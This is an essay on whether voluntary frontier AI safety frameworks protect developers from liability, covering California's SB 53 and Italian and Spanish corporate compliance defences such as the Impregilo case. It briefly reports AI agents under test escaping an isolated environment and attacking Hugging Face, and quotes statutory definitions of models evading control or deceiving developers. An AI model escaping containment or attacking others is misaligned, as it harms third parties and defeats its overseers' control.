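# Whether Voluntary AI Safety Frameworks Can Shield Developers from Liability, and What Effective Implementation Requires

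## Safety frameworks and the liabilities they might affect

A safety framework is a policy published by a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. In it, the company states which severe risks it tests its models for, which test results prompt it to act, and what safeguards it then applies. The risks include help with building biological weapons, automated cyberattacks, and a model that its developer can no longer control. Companies began publishing these policies voluntarily in 2023. By November 2025 at least twelve companies had one, more than double the number a year earlier, according to the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025).

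Companies in older industries also write down how they will prevent harm, and some legal systems reward them for it. Italian law, for instance, can exempt a company from liability for a crime if it had adopted a system for preventing that kind of crime and run it effectively, supervised by a body with autonomous powers. Whether a safety framework could protect a frontier developer from liability in the same way depends on the country, who brings the case, and what the developer can prove about how it ran the framework.

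### What a framework contains

A framework starts from risk domains, the kinds of severe harm the developer has decided to watch for. In each domain the developer sets a capability threshold, a level of model ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. Staff or outside testers check whether a model has reached the threshold by running evaluations, which are tests for a specific dangerous ability, such as breaking into a protected computer network. If the model has reached the threshold, or if the testers cannot rule out that it has, the developer adds safeguards. These might be filters on what the model will answer, monitoring of how people use it, or tighter security around its weights (the numerical parameters that make up the model, which a thief could copy). The framework also assigns decision rights, which determine who reads the test results, who may approve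 a release, and who may stop one.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind went through this sequence in 2025. Bengio and colleagues write that the companies applied enhanced safeguards to new models because their own testing could not rule out that the models might help someone create biological weapons. The evidence for what those safeguards were comes from the companies' own reporting.

The same paper describes frameworks as setting out measures that developers "intend to implement". This wording matters legally because a statement of intention is weaker than a promise, and readers of a framework often have to work out sentence by sentence which of the two the company has made.

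### How far "voluntary" still holds

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework that December. No law required either document. In May 2024, sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Zhipu.ai, agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company committed to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The companies also agreed to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, explain how they would stay below those thresholds, and assign roles and resources to the work. They committed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

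That last commitment is stronger than most of what companies had previously put in writing. But the text describes the commitments as voluntary and sets no penalty for breaking them. Each company may also change its approach if it publicly explains why. The UK government's page on the commitments (2024) records that more organisations had joined by February 2025.

A year later, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that most risk management in the industry was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were turning parts of it into law. California was one of them. New York and Illinois have since enacted their own laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

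The California statute is SB 53 (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, about a year after he vetoed a broader bill, as Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California's AI Safety Law* recounts. It took effect on 1 January 2026. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that the major developers had already made voluntary frameworks an industry practice, but it made frameworks compulsory because not all developers were reporting consistently or fully enough.

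Large developers subject to Californian law must now have a framework and follow it, though they still decide most of what goes into it. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to implementing the statute, the state trusts companies to design their own risk management because they hold much of the expertise, and gives public bodies the power to check what the companies claim.

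### What SB 53 requires

The heaviest duties fall on a "large frontier developer". This is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning, and that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. A company that meets only the computing threshold has lighter duties and need not publish a framework.

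The statute's name for a safety framework is a "frontier AI framework", and its subject is catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of these forms:

- the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
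- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- the model evades the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes harm from information that was already publicly accessible in similar form. It also excludes most of the injuries that have led people to sue AI companies so far, because those claims usually concern one person or one family.

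A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework covering ten subjects. Four match the parts described above: how the developer sets and assesses thresholds, what mitigations it applies, how it reviews its assessments and mitigations before deploying a model or using it extensively in-house, and what internal governance ensures that it does these things. The other six are how it uses outside assessors, secures unreleased model weights, responds to incidents, adopts recognised standards, updates the framework, and manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

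The statute requires the developer to describe its approach to each subject but does not prescribe one. It contains no threshold for biological or cyber capability and no minimum safeguard, so two companies could publish frameworks of very different strictness and both comply. A company can also loosen its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. These rules give developers an incentive to be vague, because precise commitments make it easier for the state to show that a developer failed to keep them.

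A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments when it releases a new model. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. A large developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with its framework, except statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. No frontier developer may retaliate against employees responsible for managing these risks who report dangers or violations.

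Section 22757.15 of California's *Business and Professions Code* penalizes a large developer that fails to publish or transmit a required document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident, or "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. For the smallest company that counts as large, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. A member of the public harmed by a breach cannot sue under these provisions, because the Act gives no private right of action for noncompliance, as the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes. Employees can, however, sue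 over retaliation.

A clause near the end of SB 53 matters more for liability than the Act's penalties do. It makes the Act's duties cumulative with those under other law, so they do not relieve anyone of other legal obligations or limit existing rights or remedies. The Act therefore gives no protection against claims on other grounds, even to a developer that has fully followed its framework. It does contain one small safe harbour, a provision that reduces or removes liability for those who meet stated conditions. If the Office of Emergency Services designates a federal incident-reporting standard as equivalent or stricter, a developer that declares its intent to follow that standard, and does so, counts as complying with California's incident-reporting section. This replaces one reporting duty with another and does not affect claims for harm.

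The first serious incident after the Act took effect showed how narrow its reporting duty is. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of a supposedly isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that California officials thought the attack did not meet the reporting threshold. Most of the definition of a critical safety incident depends on death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The rest covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to elicit such behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI later asked the state to expand the law to require developers to monitor models under training or evaluation for conduct that could breach a third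 party's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

### Three kinds of liability

Under corporate criminal liability, a prosecutor charges the company itself with an offence and has to prove it beyond reasonable doubt. A conviction can bring fines and, in some countries, a ban on certain business activities. A company acts only through people, so every legal system that punishes companies needs a rule for when one person's crime becomes the company's. Compliance defences usually attach to that rule. They free the company from liability, wholly or partly, if it had an adequate system for preventing the offence.

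Civil liability to injured people is meant to compensate them. The person harmed sues and has to prove only that the facts they allege are more likely true than not. In a negligence claim, the court decides whether the developer took reasonable care, and a safety framework might help either side on that question. In its findings for SB 53, the legislature used the language of negligence law when it wrote that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks, though a finding does not create a duty by itself.

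Regulators and attorneys general bring the third kind of case on the public's behalf, and they don't need an injured client. They typically ask for court orders and civil penalties. On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, both of which long predate frontier AI. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". He wants injunctions, the surrender of profits and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to the International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson said the suit singles the company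 out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, according to CBS News's *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has ruled on the claims. At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users, the Associated Press reported in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

Some cases fall between categories. Four days before Bonta filed, Public Citizen and three other advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same Unfair Competition Law. Their lawsuit is private, but the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) is, as its title indicates, a request for a court order rather than compensation. The groups want the companies to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy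 groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

A single event can expose a developer to private lawsuits, criminal prosecution and action by an attorney general. After the July attack, Hugging Face could in principle have sued for its losses, and a prosecutor could have considered a charge of computer intrusion. The charge would have been hard to prove because such offences generally require intent, and OpenAI says the agents took actions "that no human directed", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A defence to the criminal charge would not block claims by Hugging Face or the Attorney General unless the law that creates it also covers those claims.

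### What compliance can do for a defendant

Outside AI, legislatures and courts have given compliance with a safety standard or programme everything from decisive weight to none. The table is ordered from strongest effect to weakest.

| Legal effect | What it means | Example outside AI |
|---|---|---|
| Complete defence | Compliance rules out the claim, however persuasive the claimant's case that the company should have done more | Under a 2008 US Supreme Court ruling, patients generally cannot use state law to demand a safer design of a medical device that passed the federal regulator's most rigorous approval process |
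| Affirmative defence | The claim fails if the defendant raises its compliance and proves it | In Ohio a business can defeat certain lawsuits over a data breach by proving that it followed a written cybersecurity programme modelled on a recognised standard |
| Rebuttable presumption | The court takes it as true that the defendant is not liable until the claimant proves otherwise | Texas presumes that a manufacturer is not liable for a product design that met the mandatory federal safety standards for the risk in question |
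| Reduced penalty | The defendant remains liable but pays less | The US Environmental Protection Agency cuts or waives part of its fines for companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations |
| Evidence to weigh | The court considers compliance with everything else and may still find either way | In Great Britain either side in a road accident case can rely on whether a driver followed the Highway Code |
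| No effect | The defendant is liable regardless of how careful it was | In most American states a company that damages a neighbour's house by blasting pays for it, whatever precautions it took |

An affirmative defence and a presumption differ mainly in who has the burden of proof. A developer with an affirmative defence has to persuade the judge or jury with its own test records, approvals and incident logs. A presumption shifts that burden to the injured person, who starts with far less access to those records. Compliance that counts only as evidence offers no such protection, and a failure to comply can be used as evidence too. A driver who ignored the Highway Code, for example, can expect the other side to raise it. A developer that departs from its published framework is in much the same position, and Bonta's allegation about internal policies is an early attempt to use a developer's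 own rules against it.

An analysis of whether a framework "shields" a developer therefore needs to specify which of these effects the framework has in a given jurisdiction, against which of the three kinds of liability, and what the developer must prove. The developer might have to show only that it published a framework, or also that the safeguards in it were adequate to the risk and that staff were still applying them on the day something went wrong.

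## How Italian and Spanish law exempt a company that has a compliance model

Italy's exemption comes from Legislative Decree 231 of 2001, which broke with a centuries-old principle that only human beings can commit crimes. Mongillo calls the decree a revolution in the Italian penal system (*Flessibilità e discrezionalità nel sistema della responsabilità da reato dell'ente collettivo*). The company's liability is officially "administrative", but criminal courts decide it, usually in the same proceedings as the case against the individual (Chambers and Partners, *Anti-Corruption 2025*, 2025).

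To earn the exemption, a company needs a compliance model (an "organisation and management model" in the decree), which is a set of rules and controls that identifies where in the business crimes could happen and governs how staff make decisions there. Adopting one is not mandatory, according to the National Law Review, so compliance models are voluntary in much the same sense as safety frameworks were in California before SB 53. However, a company without one gives up its best protection if someone in the business commits a crime.

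### When a company answers for a crime

The decree applies to a company only if a person has committed a predicate offence, which is an offence on the decree's list. For any other offence, the company does not need the decree's defence. The list includes bribery, false accounting, money laundering and market manipulation, and the legislature keeps adding to it. It added bid rigging in 2023, according to *Anti-Corruption 2026* (Mancuso, Bracalente et al., 2026). The list also includes computer crimes such as unauthorised access, and *Compliance & Risk Management* (Finetto, Bottura et al., 2026) warns that a company could incur liability for these through its use of AI.

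Article 5 divides possible offenders into senior people and subordinates. Senior people are the company's representatives, directors and managers, the heads of units with financial and functional independence, and anyone who runs or controls the company in practice. Subordinates are people who work under a senior person's direction or supervision. Whether the second group includes low-level employees is disputed. The OECD's *Phase 4 Evaluation of Italy* (2022), a review of how Italy enforces the international convention against bribing foreign officials, describes a 2016 case in which a railway maintenance technician caused a fatal accident. The trial court acquitted his employer partly because he answered only to middle managers who had no autonomous powers. The OECD's examiners concluded that on this reading a company could never be liable for the crimes of low-level employees. Italian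 authorities replied that commentators unanimously read Article 5 more broadly and that the ruling was not an authoritative precedent.

The offence must also be in the company's interest or to its advantage. Interest depends on the offender's purpose, and advantage depends on what the company gained. Either is enough, so a bribe an executive pays to win the company a contract counts even if a competitor gets the contract. A company is not liable if the offender acted exclusively for their own benefit or a third party's.

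These tests are harder to apply to accidents, which nobody intends and which benefit the company only through the money it saved on safety. In a judgment published in September 2022, the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court for criminal cases, tried to stop lower courts from automatically convicting companies for isolated lapses. According to Mondaq, a company can avoid liability if it saved very little money and did not break safety rules systematically.

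Foreign companies that operate in Italy can also be liable under the decree. The Court of Cassation confirmed this in a 2020 ruling, according to the International Bar Association's *Corporate liabilities under Italian law*. Exempting them would have let them compete there without paying for the compliance models that their Italian rivals maintain.

### The conditions for the exemption

The conditions are strictest when the offender is a senior person. Under Article 6, the company is not liable if it proves all of the following:

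- before the offence, its management had adopted and effectively implemented a compliance model suitable for preventing offences of that kind
- it had given the job of supervising the model, and keeping it up to date, to a body of its own with autonomous powers of initiative and control
- the offender got round the model by fraud
- the supervisory body did not neglect its supervision or do too little of it

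The law requires fraud because a crime by someone as senior as the chief executive otherwise looks like company policy. If the chief executive had to use fraud to get around the company's controls, the court can treat the crime as a departure from that policy.

Article 6, as reproduced in Kenvue's *Testo del D.Lgs. 231/2001*, sets minimum requirements for a model, which depend on the risk of offences and how much power the company delegates. The model must identify the activities in which offences could occur, set out protocols for making and carrying out decisions in those areas, and include rules for managing money that make offences harder to finance. It must also require staff to inform the supervisory body and include a disciplinary system for people who break the rules. A company needs to identify the risky activities first, because it cannot write suitable protocols without knowing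 where its risks lie.

To be exempt, a company must have adopted its model before the offence and implemented it effectively. Adopting one afterwards can at most reduce the penalty. Under Article 7, effective implementation means checking the model periodically, changing it after significant violations or when the business changes, and disciplining people who breach it.

Article 7, which covers offences by subordinates, is less demanding. The company is liable only if a failure of direction or supervision made the offence possible, and a suitable, effectively implemented model rules out such a failure. The company does not have to show that the employee fraudulently evaded the model. Article 7 also does not expressly require a supervisory body, although in practice a company would struggle to show that it checked its model if nobody was responsible for doing so.

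The two articles also differ on who bears the burden of proof. Under Article 6, the company is not liable "if it proves" the four conditions, which makes the exemption an affirmative defence. The National Law Review explains that under Article 7, the company avoids liability unless the prosecutor provides enough evidence that it failed to implement an effective compliance programme. A company that cannot reconstruct how it ran its controls would therefore lose under the wording of Article 6 but might still win under Article 7. The courts have since narrowed this difference, most of all in the Impregilo case.

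### What a supervisory body must be like

The decree says little about the supervisory body beyond its autonomous powers. Courts and Confindustria, the main Italian employers' federation, which publishes guidelines for compliance models, have developed the requirement into four criteria:

- **Autonomy:** the body decides for itself what to inspect, has a budget and access to company records, and takes no part in the operations it reviews.
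- **Independence:** its members are not subordinate to the people they supervise and have no conflicts of interest.
- **Professional skill:** the members between them know how to inspect and audit a business and understand the offences that the model is meant to prevent.
- **Continuity:** the body works steadily through the year and documents what it does, so that supervision does not depend on a scandal to set it off.

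Borgobello (2022) explains in *Sentenza Impregilo* that the supervisory body must have a degree of autonomy from the directors but need not be outside the company. Article 6 refers to a body "of the entity". In a small company, management may do the job itself. Other companies may give it to their board of statutory auditors, a panel that Italian company law requires many of them to have. A company may also appoint outside professionals, and many combine them with internal staff.

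The body can start an inquiry without permission and demand information, and it must report weaknesses in the model and in how staff apply it. It has no general power to veto business decisions. This limit was decisive for Impregilo because the court had to judge how much supervision of a chairman the law could reasonably require.

### What the exemption leaves in place

A company that proves its defence avoids the decree's fines and disqualification sanctions, such as a ban on business activities or on contracts with public bodies. Under Article 6(5), the state may still confiscate the company's profit from the offence, or an equivalent sum if it cannot find the profit.

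For a large company, confiscation may take more money than the fine. Mongillo cites a calculation that puts the decree's general maximum fine at €1,549,370 (1,000 units at the highest value of €1,549.37 each), and notes criticism that this is too little given the resources of big companies. He also reports that courts very rarely impose disqualification sanctions at the end of a trial, since companies have strong reasons to repair the damage beforehand. Confiscation has no fixed maximum, and he describes it as the sanction companies fear most. If the crime was profitable, the exemption can therefore spare a company the fine but leave it exposed to a larger confiscation. Avoiding a conviction may still be worth more to the company than avoiding the fine.

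A company acquitted in criminal court because of its compliance model may still owe the victim damages. The decree governs the company's liability to the state for the offence, but compensation falls under the Civil Code. Under Article 2049 of the Code, an employer must compensate people whom its employees wrongfully injure in the course of their duties, even if it shows that it chose and supervised those employees carefully.

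### The Impregilo litigation

On 24 February 2003 Impregilo, then one of Italy's largest construction companies, put its subsidiary Imprepar into liquidation. The next day it told the market that the liquidation accounts would roughly break even, and on 10 March it announced that Imprepar could repay its debts to the banks and to Impregilo. The trial judge later found both statements false, and the liquidator's own estimates contradicted the claim about breaking even. Fusco and Paliero (2022) describe the charges in detail. Fusco prosecuted the case at trial, and Paliero is a professor of criminal law.

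Prosecutors charged Impregilo's chairman and chief executive with market manipulation, a predicate offence, for spreading false news that could noticeably move the company's share price. The two men had altered figures from the company's technical staff before releasing them. The case against them ended when the limitation period ran out, but the case against the company continued because the decree makes a company's liability independent of the individual's conviction. The court only has to establish that the offence took place.

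The prosecutors also accused the company over a quarterly report that gave a profit ratio of 5.2% when the true figure was 5.0%. The judge dismissed that charge because the difference, €5.9 million on a turnover of more than €2 billion, was too small to affect the share price. The courts issued five rulings in the litigation over the Imprepar statements.

| Date of decision | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
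| 17 November 2009 | Milan trial court | Acquitted Impregilo under Article 6 |
| 21 March 2012 | Milan Court of Appeal | Upheld the acquittal |
| 18 December 2013, with reasons published on 30 January 2014 | Court of Cassation, Fifth Section | Annulled the acquittal and ordered a new appeal |
| 10 December 2014 | Milan Court of Appeal | Acquitted Impregilo again, this time for lack of proof that the offence had taken place |
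| 11 November 2021, with reasons published on 15 June 2022 | Court of Cassation, Sixth Section | Rejected the prosecutors' appeal and made the acquittal final |

Impregilo had adopted its compliance model before the offence, and the model listed market manipulation among the crimes to prevent. It required at least two people to take part in any risky activity. Price-sensitive press releases went through a four-stage procedure, and the information had to be complete, timely, adequate and not selective. Internal offices prepared the draft, and the chairman and chief executive released the final text. The model's weak point was its supervisory body, which consisted of a single compliance officer, an employee who reported directly to the chairman. The chairman was one of the two people whose crimes the model had to prevent.

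In 2009 the trial judge acquitted Impregilo because he found its model adequate. According to the summary of the judgment by the Tribunale di Milano (2009), a court must judge a model as things stood before the offence. Impregilo had adopted its model promptly, had followed Confindustria's guidelines, and already had internal controls in line with the Italian stock exchange's code of conduct. The offence also took place only a few years after the decree came into force, when companies had little experience to draw on. The judge concluded that the chairman and chief executive had fraudulently evaded the procedure, and the appeal court agreed.

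The Court of Cassation annulled the lower court's decision in its first ruling on whether a compliance model was adequate. It agreed with the prosecutors that the two executives had not needed to evade the model, because the model let them rewrite a press release on their own. *«Razionalità» e «irrazionalità» della Cassazione in tema di idoneità dei modelli organizzativi* (Bernasconi, 2014) reproduces the court's reasoning and comments on it.

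The court first said, in Impregilo's favour, that a judge may not find a model inadequate just because someone committed the crime it was meant to prevent. But it also said that following an industry federation's guidelines does not make a model adequate, even if the Ministry of Justice has had the chance to comment on them. Guidelines are a starting point that the company must adapt to its own business. Bernasconi agrees with this part of the ruling and adds that generic procedures, or procedures with gaps, cannot meet the decree's conditions.

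Market manipulation through false news is an offence of communication, so the court focused on the release of the statement, whereas Impregilo's controls applied to the draft. The lower courts' findings suggested that the chairman and chief executive did not have to show the compliance officer the final version. The judges wrote that if the officer could not even record a dissenting opinion on the final text to warn its readers, the supervision required by Article 6 was a "simulacrum". They added that supervision is real only if the supervisor is not subordinate to the person supervised, and this officer was subordinate to the chairman.

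The Court of Cassation found another flaw in the acquittal, which had treated the alteration of the draft as fraudulent evasion. The court read Article 6 as requiring deception aimed at the company's own controls, and it treated the deception of investors as part of the underlying crime. Fraudulent evasion must be deceptive, falsifying, oblique or devious. Two executives who replace figures that their position allows them to replace are abusing their power, and they need not deceive anyone inside the company to do so. On this view, a weak model undermines the defence in two ways, because it does not stop the offender and it lets the offender act without the fraud that the defence requires.

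The Milan court acquitted Impregilo again, the prosecutors appealed again, and in 2022 a different section of the Court of Cassation sided with the company. According to Borgobello, the judges accepted that the compliance officer's dependence on the chairman was a weakness, but held that a gap in the model makes a company liable only if it caused the offence. A judge must imagine that the company had a proper model at the time and ask whether the offence would then have been foreseeable and avoidable.

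In this case the court held that even a fully independent supervisory body could not have vetted the chairman's press releases in advance. Such a body's task is to identify and report weaknesses in the model, and approving what the company's top representatives say to the market before they say it would turn it into a second management. Company law gave the chairman and chief executive powers that carried a margin of autonomy, which no model could have removed. The compliance officer's lack of independence had therefore not caused the crime.

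The judges also found fraud, although the 2014 ruling had applied the same definition to the same facts and found only abuse of power. The model set out a procedure with several stages and several participants, and the two executives had used their autonomy to bypass it by issuing their own statements.

The reasoning on causation protects companies from conviction over irrelevant defects, such as a missing signature on a training record when the training would not have prevented the bribe. But it also means that the more freedom the law gives to the people at the top, the less a supervisory body can be expected to stop them, and the more easily the company can argue that a better body would have changed nothing. In 2014 the court had asked whether the compliance officer could at least make an objection known, and had not demanded a veto. Someone who reports to the chairman is less likely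 to object than someone who does not. The argument that prior control would amount to management is more convincing against a veto than against a right to dissent.

The ruling also gave some weight to industry guidelines. Following them does not guarantee an acquittal, because a compliance model must fit the particular company. But according to Borgobello, a judge who faults a company that followed approved or widely accepted guidelines must give fuller reasons. This helped Impregilo, whose model largely reproduced Confindustria's guidelines.

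### Who has to prove that the model was adequate

In the same 2022 ruling, the Court of Cassation held that the prosecution must prove organisational fault, meaning the company's failure to organise itself so as to prevent the offence. This is hard to reconcile with Article 6, which exempts the company if "it proves" that the conditions are met. In the joint note with Fusco, Paliero writes that the judges in effect changed this to "if it is proved". He finds no gap or ambiguity in the wording that would call for interpretation, and notes that rewriting a statute in this way is normally the role of the Constitutional Court.

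Paliero nonetheless defends the result. Article 6, read literally, conflicts with the presumption of innocence in the Italian constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights. A burden that almost no company could meet would also defeat the decree's purpose, since companies would have little reason to invest in prevention. An earlier ruling in the ThyssenKrupp case, about a fatal fire at a Turin steelworks, had also denied that the decree reverses the burden of proof. But Paliero reads that ruling as relying on the prosecution's duty to prove the underlying crime, and the 2022 ruling as extending that duty to the adequacy of the model.

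Later decisions have taken the same approach. Portolano Cavallo's *The meaning of Organizational Fault in the latest rulings from Italian courts* describes a judgment in which the Court of Cassation held that not having a compliance model does not by itself prove organisational fault. In decision 570 of 2023, the court annulled a conviction based on a general statement that the company's model was inadequate. According to Portolano Cavallo's *A new ruling from the Italian Supreme Court*, the lower court should have examined the company's actual organisation, identified a specific deficiency, and shown that it was causally connected to the offence.

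The change helps a company with a model, but less than it might seem, because the company holds the records that show whether staff followed the model. Once a prosecutor points to a plausible gap, a company that can't produce minutes, inspection reports or approvals is in a poor position, whatever the formal rule. The wording of Article 6 has not changed either, and a company preparing for trial would be unwise to assume that every judge will read it as the Sixth Section did.

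### Spain's version, and those of Chile and Peru

Spain introduced criminal liability for companies in 2010 and gave them a detailed compliance defence in 2015, when it rewrote Article 31 bis of its Penal Code. Mongillo writes that Spain practically cloned the Italian rules. As in Italy, a company can be liable only for offences to which the law expressly extends corporate liability, and different rules apply to senior people and subordinates. If a senior person commits the offence for the company's direct or indirect benefit, the company is exempt under four conditions that closely follow the Italian ones: it had an effective model in place before the offence, a supervisory body with autonomous powers oversaw the model, the offender fraudulently evaded the model, and the supervisory body did not neglect its supervision. If a subordinate commits the offence, the company is liable only if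 those in charge seriously failed to supervise, and an adequate, effectively implemented model is enough to exempt it.

The Spanish legislature did make some changes:

- The model need not be suitable for preventing the offence outright. It is enough if it would have significantly reduced the risk.
- A company can use a body that already has the legal task of supervising its internal controls, in place of a new supervisory body.
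- If the company can prove only part of the conditions, the court can reduce its penalty.

Even a flawed model has some value, because it may reduce the penalty. The exemption does not cover civil liability. Under the Penal Code, an employer must pay for the damage from crimes that its employees commit in the course of their work if the employees cannot pay.

Article 31 bis exempts the company if the conditions are met, but does not specify who must prove that they are. In Circular 1/2016, issued in January 2016, the office of Spain's chief public prosecutor told prosecutors that they should prove the crime and its connection with the company, and that the company should prove that its model met the legal requirements. In the office's view, a crime by a senior person, or by an employee whom the company seriously failed to supervise, is enough to make the company liable, and the compliance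 model is a reason not to punish a company that is otherwise liable.

The circular also advised prosecutors, when judging a model, to look for a real commitment to lawful conduct among the company's leaders and not to treat an outside firm's certificate as conclusive. They should give particular weight to cases in which the company itself discovered and reported the offence. The supervisory body must belong to the company, though it can outsource some of its work. Preferably none of its members, or at least not all of them, should be directors, so that supervision and management stay separate in practice.

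A month later, the Supreme Court took a different view of the burden of proof. Judgment 154/2016, of 29 February 2016, concerned companies involved in smuggling cocaine hidden in machinery shipped between Venezuela and Spain. All fifteen judges of the criminal chamber heard the case, and the majority held that the lack of adequate prevention and control measures is the core of corporate liability and so part of the offence. The prosecution must therefore prove that lack, as it must prove any other element of a crime. Requiring a company to prove that it was well organised would give companies a weaker presumption of innocence than people have.

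Seven judges disagreed. They argued that the law makes the company liable for the offences it describes, and that the model is a ground for exemption, which the company should prove like any other defendant who relies on one. They saw no reason to treat companies better than individuals. Both sides appealed to equal treatment with human defendants, but they differed on whether a company's poor organisation is part of the crime or its good organisation is a defence.

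The dispute did not affect the outcome because the case involved no serious compliance model to assess. That limits how much the majority's statement settles, although the Supreme Court soon repeated the position in another judgment. Italian and Spanish judges have therefore reached similar answers, but the Italian judges had to interpret their way around explicit wording in the law, while Spanish law did not address the question.

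Chile and Peru have related systems, which Mongillo thinks Italy's decree probably inspired. Chile's Law 20.393 of 2009 at first covered a handful of offences, such as bribery and money laundering, and a 2023 reform extended it to a wide range of economic crimes. It requires the company to put one or more people with adequate independence in charge of its prevention model. Peru's Law 30424 of 2016 also exempts companies with an adequate prevention model. The securities regulator examines the model before the court does and gives prosecutors a technical report on it.

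### How often the defence succeeds

Companies have rarely won with this defence in Italy, at least in the cases that Italian authorities report. When the OECD evaluated the country in 2011, the defence had succeeded once. For the 2022 evaluation, Italian authorities could identify only one more success, the acquittal of the railway technician's employer, which had a suitable model for preventing workplace accidents. This count does not cover all Italian judgments and omits Impregilo's final victory earlier in 2022.

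The figures also do not give a success rate, because most of the foreign bribery cases that the OECD examined ended in a negotiated settlement, without any ruling on the company's model. Mongillo observes that the decree has been slow to come into regular use in the courts generally, partly because prosecutors often do not open a case against the company. A small number of acquittals may therefore reflect the shortage of contested cases as much as the quality of the models.

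The defence failed for different reasons in three foreign bribery cases described by the OECD. In the first, about gas facilities in Nigeria, the courts found that the model existed only "on paper" and would not even have made the crime more difficult. In the second, about oil and gas contracts in Algeria, the trial court found the company's checks on intermediaries inadequate, though an appeal court later acquitted the company on other grounds. In the third, a logistics company accused over payments in Niger and the Democratic Republic of Congo had adopted its model only after the offence.

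In 2023 a Milan court convicted Johnson & Johnson Medical under Article 7 because its compliance model was inadequate and the company had not implemented it effectively, according to Macchi di Cellere Gangemi's *Liability Of Entities Pursuant To Article 231/01* (2023). In 2024 the same court acquitted another company of liability for false corporate statements because its model was suitable. Rödl & Partner's *Italy* (2024) describes that judgment as consistent with the 2022 Impregilo ruling because the judges did not infer the company's fault from the offence alone.

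The main complaint against the courts had long been that judges concluded almost automatically from the fact of a crime that the company's model was inadequate. Vernero and Artusi (2022) write that critics repeatedly made this accusation over the decree's first twenty years. Many companies came to regard compliance as an extra burden with no concrete benefit. If the recent rulings hold, a company has better reason to expect a court to examine its model on the merits.

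Prosecutors told the OECD that medium-sized and large businesses often have good compliance models on paper, but that finding out how a company applied its model takes a lot of time and sometimes requires an expert. They had no guidelines for assessing models, although one prosecutor said that training and exchanges of practice had covered the subject.

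## Applying the Italian defence to a frontier AI developer

In autumn 2026, Italy added a specific offence concerning the safety of AI systems to Decree 231's list of predicate offences. Before then, a prosecutor who wanted to charge a developer had to find a general offence that fitted, such as unauthorised access to a computer.

It did so in two steps. Law 132 of 23 September 2025, published in the Gazzetta Ufficiale as *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025), gave the government a year to adapt Italian law to the AI Act, the European Union regulation that sorts AI systems by the risk of their use and imposes duties to match. According to Agenda Digitale's *Decreto AI* (2026), the law required the government to create offences of failing to adopt or update security measures where the failure puts life, safety or national security in concrete danger.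 The government also had to specify how liability depends on the control that a person or company actually had over the system. Picotti, in *I contenuti penali della legge sull'intelligenza artificiale*, objects that the instructions on new offences lack clear guiding criteria.

The government then issued two decrees, both in force. Legislative Decree 160 of 9 September 2026 took effect on 30 September and contains the new offence and the civil rules. Legislative Decree 179 of 7 October took effect on 23 October and, according to In Terris' *Competenze e governance dell'IA* (2026), divides supervisory powers among national authorities and sets up spaces for supervised testing.

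### The offence of omitting safety measures

Decree 160 added Article 437-bis to the Criminal Code. The table follows the account of the published text in Mondaq's *Intelligenza Artificiale* (2026).

| Conduct | Fault | Prison term if it endangers life or safety | Prison term if it endangers national security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitting prescribed technical safety measures, or human oversight, for the design, training, production or marketing of a high-risk AI system | Intent | 1 to 5 years | 2 to 8 years |
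| The same omission | Gross negligence | The same, reduced by a sixth to a third | The same, reduced by a sixth to a third |
| Altering a high-risk AI system | Intent | 2 to 6 years | 3 to 10 years |

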